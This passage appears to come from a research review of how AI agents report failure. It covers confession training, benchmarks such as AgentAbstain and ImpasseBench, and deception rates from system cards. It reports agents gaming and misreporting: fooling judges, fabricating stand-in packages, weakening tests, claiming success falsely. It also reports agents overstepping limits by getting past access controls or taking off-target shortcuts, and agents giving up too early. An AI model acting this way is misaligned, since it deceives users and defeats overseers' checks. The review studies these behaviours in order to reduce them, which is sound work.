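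But a number is a poor failure report. A user who reads "5% likely to be submitted" doesn't learn that the session has expired or that signing in would fix it. Confidence in individual claims would be more useful, such as a high figure for "I entered the amount" and a low one for "the expense is in the system". Wu and colleagues trained a version that states a confidence for each step of its final solution, although the training data showed only whether the final answer was right. They took the lowest of these figures as the confidence in the whole answer. This worked better for judging steps than multiplying the figures, because ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, which is suitably low for a wrong answer even though each step is still overconfident. With the lowest figure, the chance that a correct step had a higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 0.62 before training to 0.79. An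 agent's closing message could use the same format, and the developer could check many of its claims against the environment.

### Whether the misconduct continues

OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it. In the word-count experiment, the model kept learning to trick the judge with false labels while it learned to admit the trick. An agent that guesses a password and files the expense would get full reward for both the task and the confession, so training would make both the guess and the confession more likely.

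Deducting points for misconduct that the agent admits brings back the incentive to lie. Suppose cheating earns 1 on the task, admitting it takes that 1 away, and a confession that the judge accepts earns $r$. An agent that cheats and admits it gets $r$ in total. An agent that cheats, denies it, and fools the judge half the time gets $1 + r/2$ on average. Honesty earns more only if $r$ is greater than 2, or greater than 10 if the agent can fool the judge 90% of the time. These figures assume that the judge accepts every honest confession and that an agent caught in a false denial loses only the confession reward. A large reward for honesty could thus make the deduction workable in principle, but only with a judge that is hard to fool.

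A developer can avoid the conflict by penalizing misconduct only when other evidence reveals it, such as a record of failed logins, and using confessions to find weaknesses in the tasks. If several agents admit that they passed a test by hard-coding its expected outputs, the developer can repair the test before the next round of training so that hard-coding no longer works. The agents that confessed lose no reward from that attempt.

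The confession helps users only if they see it. OpenAI found that the model sometimes admitted in its confession what it had hidden in its main answer, but a user who reads "Your expense has been submitted" is still misled if the admission goes to a log nobody opens. The company running the agent would have to request a confession after every task and either show it to the user or have the agent correct its closing message.

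## What has been measured in agents that use tools

Experiments that vary the reward for admitting failure have mostly used small models that give single answers. Other researchers have tested far stronger models with tools on tasks that the models could not or should not finish. Those tests did not change the models' training, so they show how agents behave when blocked and how much a different prompt or tool changes that behavior, but not what a reward would do. Evidence about rewards in the strongest models has to come from their developers, and OpenAI has described one such reward.

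### Acting and declining

AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Each pair consists of a solvable task and a near copy in which acting would be wrong. In 166 pairs, the agent can find the problem in the request or the list of tools before it does anything. In the other 97, the problem appears only in what the tools return. Language models built the environments and tasks, and three human reviewers each judged between 94% and 98% of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed.

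An agent must go ahead with the task to pass the solvable version, and must explicitly decline or ask for clarification, without having taken the action the task was about, to pass the other version. A program checks the tool-call record for that action, and a language model judges the closing message. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it passes both versions, so giving up on everything scores zero. An agent that ignored the content and acted with probability $x$ would pass both versions with probability $x(1-x)$, which is at most 25%.

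Liu and colleagues ran each task once with each of 17 models. The table gives percentages.

| Agent | Passed solvable version | Passed other version | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always acts | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always declines | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

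Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 tied for the best score but had opposite weaknesses. Gemini acted too often, while Opus was the only model that did better at declining than at acting. Opus failed 23.5% of the solvable versions. Those failures may include both lazy reports and attempts that never reached the required action, which the score penalizes equally.

Within a model, passing the solvable version of a pair was associated with a slightly lower chance of passing the version that called for declining, with an average correlation of −0.10. Liu and colleagues conclude that developers need to train restraint as a separate objective. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't train any models, so their results don't show that such training would work.

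The kind of obstacle made a large difference. The models passed both versions in 61% of pairs about missing or failing tools, 33% of pairs about contradictory instructions, and 28% of pairs about conflicting evidence. An error message is much harder to overlook than two records that disagree. The models were no more careful when a mistake would change something, correctly declining 58.5% of the tasks that involved such a change and 61.8% of the tasks that only asked for information.

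Across all the versions that called for declining, agents correctly declined in 59.9% of runs, delivered a result anyway in 19.7%, and neither acted nor said that they had declined in 17.8%. The remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, are the most worrying for anyone who wants to reward honest reports, because the judge read the closing message as a refusal when in most cases the agent had already acted. A reward based on the message alone would have rewarded all 115 runs, while the check on tool calls caught 98 of them.

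### Continuing after the evidence is in

Only some of these failures happen because the agent missed the problem. When the problem appeared during an AgentAbstain task, 74% of failures came after a tool had already returned the relevant information. ImpasseBench, a benchmark by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, measures what coding agents do after receiving such information.

It starts from 102 solvable bug repairs in ten Python projects and adds 12 kinds of fault:

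- Six are persistent barriers, such as a source folder that the agent can't write to. The agent should check for a way around that it is allowed to use, then ask for help.
- Three prevent testing but still allow useful edits. The agent should save its work and state that it is unverified.
- Two are temporary and disappear when the agent retries.
- In the last, the reported bug no longer exists, and the agent should report that.

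An agent fails on the temporary faults if it hands over at the first error, and on the persistent barriers if it never hands over. The researchers also kept all 102 tasks without a fault to see whether agents became worse at ordinary repairs.

Eight models ran on nearly every combination twice, once with the basic tools and once with an added tool for filing a help ticket, for 19,371 runs in total. The basic tools already let an agent end its work and mark it as unverified, so agents could be honest without the ticket. The table shows the results for persistent barriers.

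| Measure | Basic tools | With ticket tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of that evidence | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that hit the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |
| Runs that stopped before sufficient evidence | 1.34% | 0.85% |

The unsafe requests included attempts to get past access controls and to weaken the tests. In the persistent-barrier runs, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. If the agent reports failure at that point instead of continuing, it also has no opportunity to try a workaround.

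The improvement required no training, but the ticket tool came with instructions to use it for persistent faults, and these may have contributed as much as the tool did. The effect varied widely between models. The share of Kimi K2.5's runs that hit the limit fell by 73 percentage points. The two GPT-5.6 models never hit the limit even without the tool, but the tool cut the number of calls they made after they had enough evidence from 10 or 11 to between 2 and 4. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of its runs on persistent barriers.

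Even that lowest rate would give reinforcement learning enough tickets to work with. If the tickets were spread evenly over the tasks, about 83% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one ticket. Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest using their labels for evidence, recovery attempts and complete handoffs as training rewards, but they haven't tried it.

The ticket tool did little harm on tasks that the agents could finish. The success rate on repairs without faults changed by at most 3.9 percentage points for any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. On temporary faults, agents filed a ticket without attempting a repair in ten of about 1,600 runs, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of the ten came from GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A reward for tickets could lead agents to file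 them before attempting a repair more often, so training tasks would need to include faults that clear on a retry.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also measured how much a ticket helps when someone acts on it. They gave Qwen3-Coder 30B a monitor that detects telling combinations of errors and reminds the agent to review what work remains possible. When the agent filed an acceptable ticket, a script removed the fault and let the agent continue. On 102 new tasks with persistent barriers, the monitor raised the share of runs with an accepted ticket from 16.3% to 42.5% and the share of completed repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%.

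About half of the accepted tickets therefore led to a finished repair, close to the model's 50% success rate on tasks without a fault. If help comes at once, a ticket restores nearly the full chance of success. In this case, that would justify giving a good ticket about half the reward of a finished repair, and less if the user needs an hour to restore access.

Tickets also differ in quality. The judging model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated 74.1% of them sufficient for somebody to act on. Kimi K2.5 filed tickets in 82.0% of its runs on persistent barriers, but only 52.7% of them were sufficient, compared with 86.9% of the few that Qwen3-Coder 30B filed. A flat reward per ticket would favor Kimi's behavior. The judge was blind to which model had written each ticket, but it rated 92.1% of its own sufficient, the highest share for any model, so small differences between models don't mean much.

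### Clear rules and a way to stop

The ticket tool worked well in ImpasseBench, but giving agents a way to report failure isn't always enough. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a supervised project at Uppsala University, studied agents that prepare a software project so that its tests can run. The impossible projects each needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get. If the tests passed anyway, the agent must have made a stand-in for the package or changed the tests.

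In two published agent systems, Repo2Run and SetupX, the agents nearly always fabricated a stand-in for the missing package, and the systems mostly recorded these runs as successes. In SetupX, a prompt rule forbidding stand-ins reduced fabrication from 16 of 16 runs to 15 of 24. Some agents quoted the rule and then described the stand-in as part of the normal setup.

Matter then built a simpler agent to test the remedies separately. It could always explain a failure in its closing message. The table shows how many of 16 runs on two impossible projects ended in fabrication.

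| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule and no reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy against gaming the tests | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| Policy that also forbids stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| Policy that also forbids stand-ins, and reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| Direct rule in the system message | 3 | 0 |
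| Direct rule, and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

When Matter added only the reporting tool, neither model ever used it, so a training reward for reports would have had nothing to reinforce. Most models began reporting only when given a rule that named the forbidden behavior.

Preventing fabrication also didn't guarantee that the model would report failure. With the direct rule alone, Qwen fabricated in 3 runs and used up all 60 steps in the other 13. When it also had a tool that ended the run, it reported failure in 15 of 16 runs. Counting only cheating would have shown little difference between the two conditions, but the second is much better for users.

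The surrounding instructions also affected fabrication. In SetupX, the full remedy eliminated fabrication once the agent could file a report through the same kind of tool call as its other actions. In Repo2Run, 13 of 16 runs still fabricated under those conditions. Fabrication stopped only when Matter also removed a reminder shown after every step and replaced the prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing tests. Matter made both changes together, so either could be responsible.

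The samples are small and include only two impossible projects. The check for lazy reports is even weaker because it used only one solvable project. That project had a documented setup script, and the agents completed it every time without filing a report. An earlier test better shows why giving up early can be wrong. Matter removed a component from each of three real projects where a public source still contained it, and SetupX found and restored all three.

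A larger experiment had broadly similar results. According to Matter, Francesca Gomez gave eight models a reporting tool, a policy against gaming the tests, or both. Cheating fell from 23.6% of runs to 15.0% with the tool, 9.7% with the policy and 5.3% with both, without a detectable loss in completed tasks. When agents reported a defect in the task, their diagnosis was right 99.4% of the time.

### Search agents told that nothing was found

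A coding agent usually gets an error message when something fails, but a search agent often gets irrelevant results, because search tools return their best matches even when none contains the answer. *Search Engines Never Say No* tests whether agents give up more readily when the tool reports that it found nothing reliable. The researchers asked each of 557 questions twice, once with a full collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and once after removing the passages that contained the answer.

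The table shows how often agents declined the questions whose answers the researchers had removed, averaged over two sets of questions.

| Agents | Ordinary search results | Instruction in the system prompt | Tool reports no reliable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not tested | Under 1% |

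For the first three agents, a short message from the tool worked far better than an instruction given in advance, and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The wording of the message mattered, especially for Haiku. On one set of questions, Haiku declined to answer 15.6% with ordinary results, 25.3% when the tool returned only a code for "no result", 34.2% when it added an explanation, and 69.6% when it also suggested another search or the answer "unknown". A warning placed above the usual irrelevant passages had almost no effect.

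When the tool reported finding nothing, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory, and together they were right on 39% of these questions. Opus was right about as often as it was wrong, so declining every question would not clearly have served the user better. An agent could give its best guess and still report truthfully that the search had failed. The user needs to know that the answer didn't come from the search, but the scoring only sorts final answers into correct, wrong, declined and missing, so it doesn't show whether the models disclosed this.

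This test has no penalty for giving up on questions that the agent could answer. In the main comparison, the tool was told which questions had lost their answers and never reported failure on the others, so accuracy on those couldn't fall. Real tools would make errors, as a language model did when the researchers used it as the detector, with Qwen3-8B as the agent. The detector correctly reported failure at least once on 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, but also wrongly did so on 28% and 36% of the answerable ones. An agent that has learned to give up after such a report will also give up when the report is wrong.

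### What OpenAI says it rewarded

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is the clearest public statement that a developer rewarded a leading model for admitting failure. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking this way on tasks that could not be completed. After this training, the model misled users much less often than o3 did, and on the coding tasks its rate was lower than o3's for 10 of 11 types of obstacle.

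Gpt-5-thinking improved far less over o3 on AbstentionBench than it did with missing inputs, which its training had covered. AbstentionBench is a set of questions that have no proper answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise. Gpt-5-thinking recognized 53% of the cases that called for abstention, compared with 44% for o3. The smaller improvement suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the kinds of obstacle it had trained on. But AbstentionBench tests single answers, so it doesn't show how well the training carried over to new obstacles for agents.

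The system card's account of this training doesn't give the size of the reward or a comparison with the same model trained without it. Its deception rates also can't rule out that the model reported failure without making a real attempt at the task.

Measured deception rates also depend heavily on how deception is defined. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes tests by Apollo Research, an outside organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI models. When Apollo adopted a stricter definition for one impossible coding task, the measured rate on that task dropped from 57% to 2.1%. OpenAI's figures come from different tests, but they too are comparable only with results that use the same definition.

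OpenAI repeated its deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking and has continued to measure deception since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, the company's newest flagship, with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed an unavailable search tool, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra.

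Another test of Astra is closer to the expired session on the expense form. The agent runs into a barrier, such as an access error, and fails if it then looks for another way to do what the barrier was meant to prevent. Sol failed in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training ended, so Astra can't have trained on it.

OpenAI explains these results differently from GPT-5's. It credits the penalties for cheating and unauthorized actions in Astra's training, along with changes to the training data and to the grading in reinforcement learning. It doesn't credit a reward for admitting failure. A penalty for workarounds and a reward for reports can have similar effects, because both make stopping more attractive than a workaround. But an agent can avoid the penalty by trying harmless steps until its budget runs out, as Qwen did under Matter's direct rule.

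OpenAI's hardest test for Astra leaves that possibility open. The models were given extremely difficult security exercises with a tempting shortcut outside the assigned target. Sol tried the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs, and the reported figures don't show how many of the others ended in an honest failure report.

### Whether rewards explain the differences

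Search-R1 almost never declined a question. Its developers trained it from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a reward for matching the right answer and nothing for "unknown", and the researchers who tested it suggest that this reward explains the result. But they didn't test the model Search-R1 started from, and Search-R1 used its own prompt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the reward matters, because they varied it while training search agents from the same family of models.

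For larger models, we can roughly check the effect of OpenAI's training with the AgentAbstain results. If rewarding models for admitting failure on tasks with broken tools had a lasting effect, OpenAI's models should do especially well when tools fail. The table shows how often each model correctly declined, counting only task pairs in which it had passed the solvable version.

| Model | A needed tool is missing | A tool fails during the task |
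|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 92.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.5% | 31.0% |

From GPT-5 onward, OpenAI's models declined at least 93% of the time when a tool failed. Among the other developers' models that Liu and colleagues tested, only Opus 4.7 did as well. That fits the explanation, but GPT-4o, which came out a year before GPT-5, had already reached 81%. The pattern also doesn't hold when tools were missing, where GPT-5.1 declined less than half the time. Each column has fewer than 40 pairs. OpenAI's statement about the reward concerns gpt-5-thinking, so the later models may have been trained differently.

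In the same results, greater willingness to decline broken tasks may come with lower success on solvable ones. GPT-5 passed only 62% of the solvable versions, though it declined the broken-tool version of every task it passed. GPT-5.2 passed 58% of the solvable versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often carried on after a tool failed, passed roughly 80%. The lower pass rates could come from giving up too readily or from simply failing to carry out the task, and telling these apart would require reading the failed runs.

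GPT-5 behaved very differently when the obstacle was a contradiction. Matter reports results from ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks have tests that conflict with the written requirements. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the simple tasks, but on only 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report such conflicts. On tasks in larger software projects, the instruction reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%, while the option to ask a human for help brought it down to 9%. Although its training rewarded admitting failure, GPT-5 still needed to be told to report this kind of obstacle. OpenAI's examples of that training don't include contradictory tests, which may have been too different for the training to carry over.
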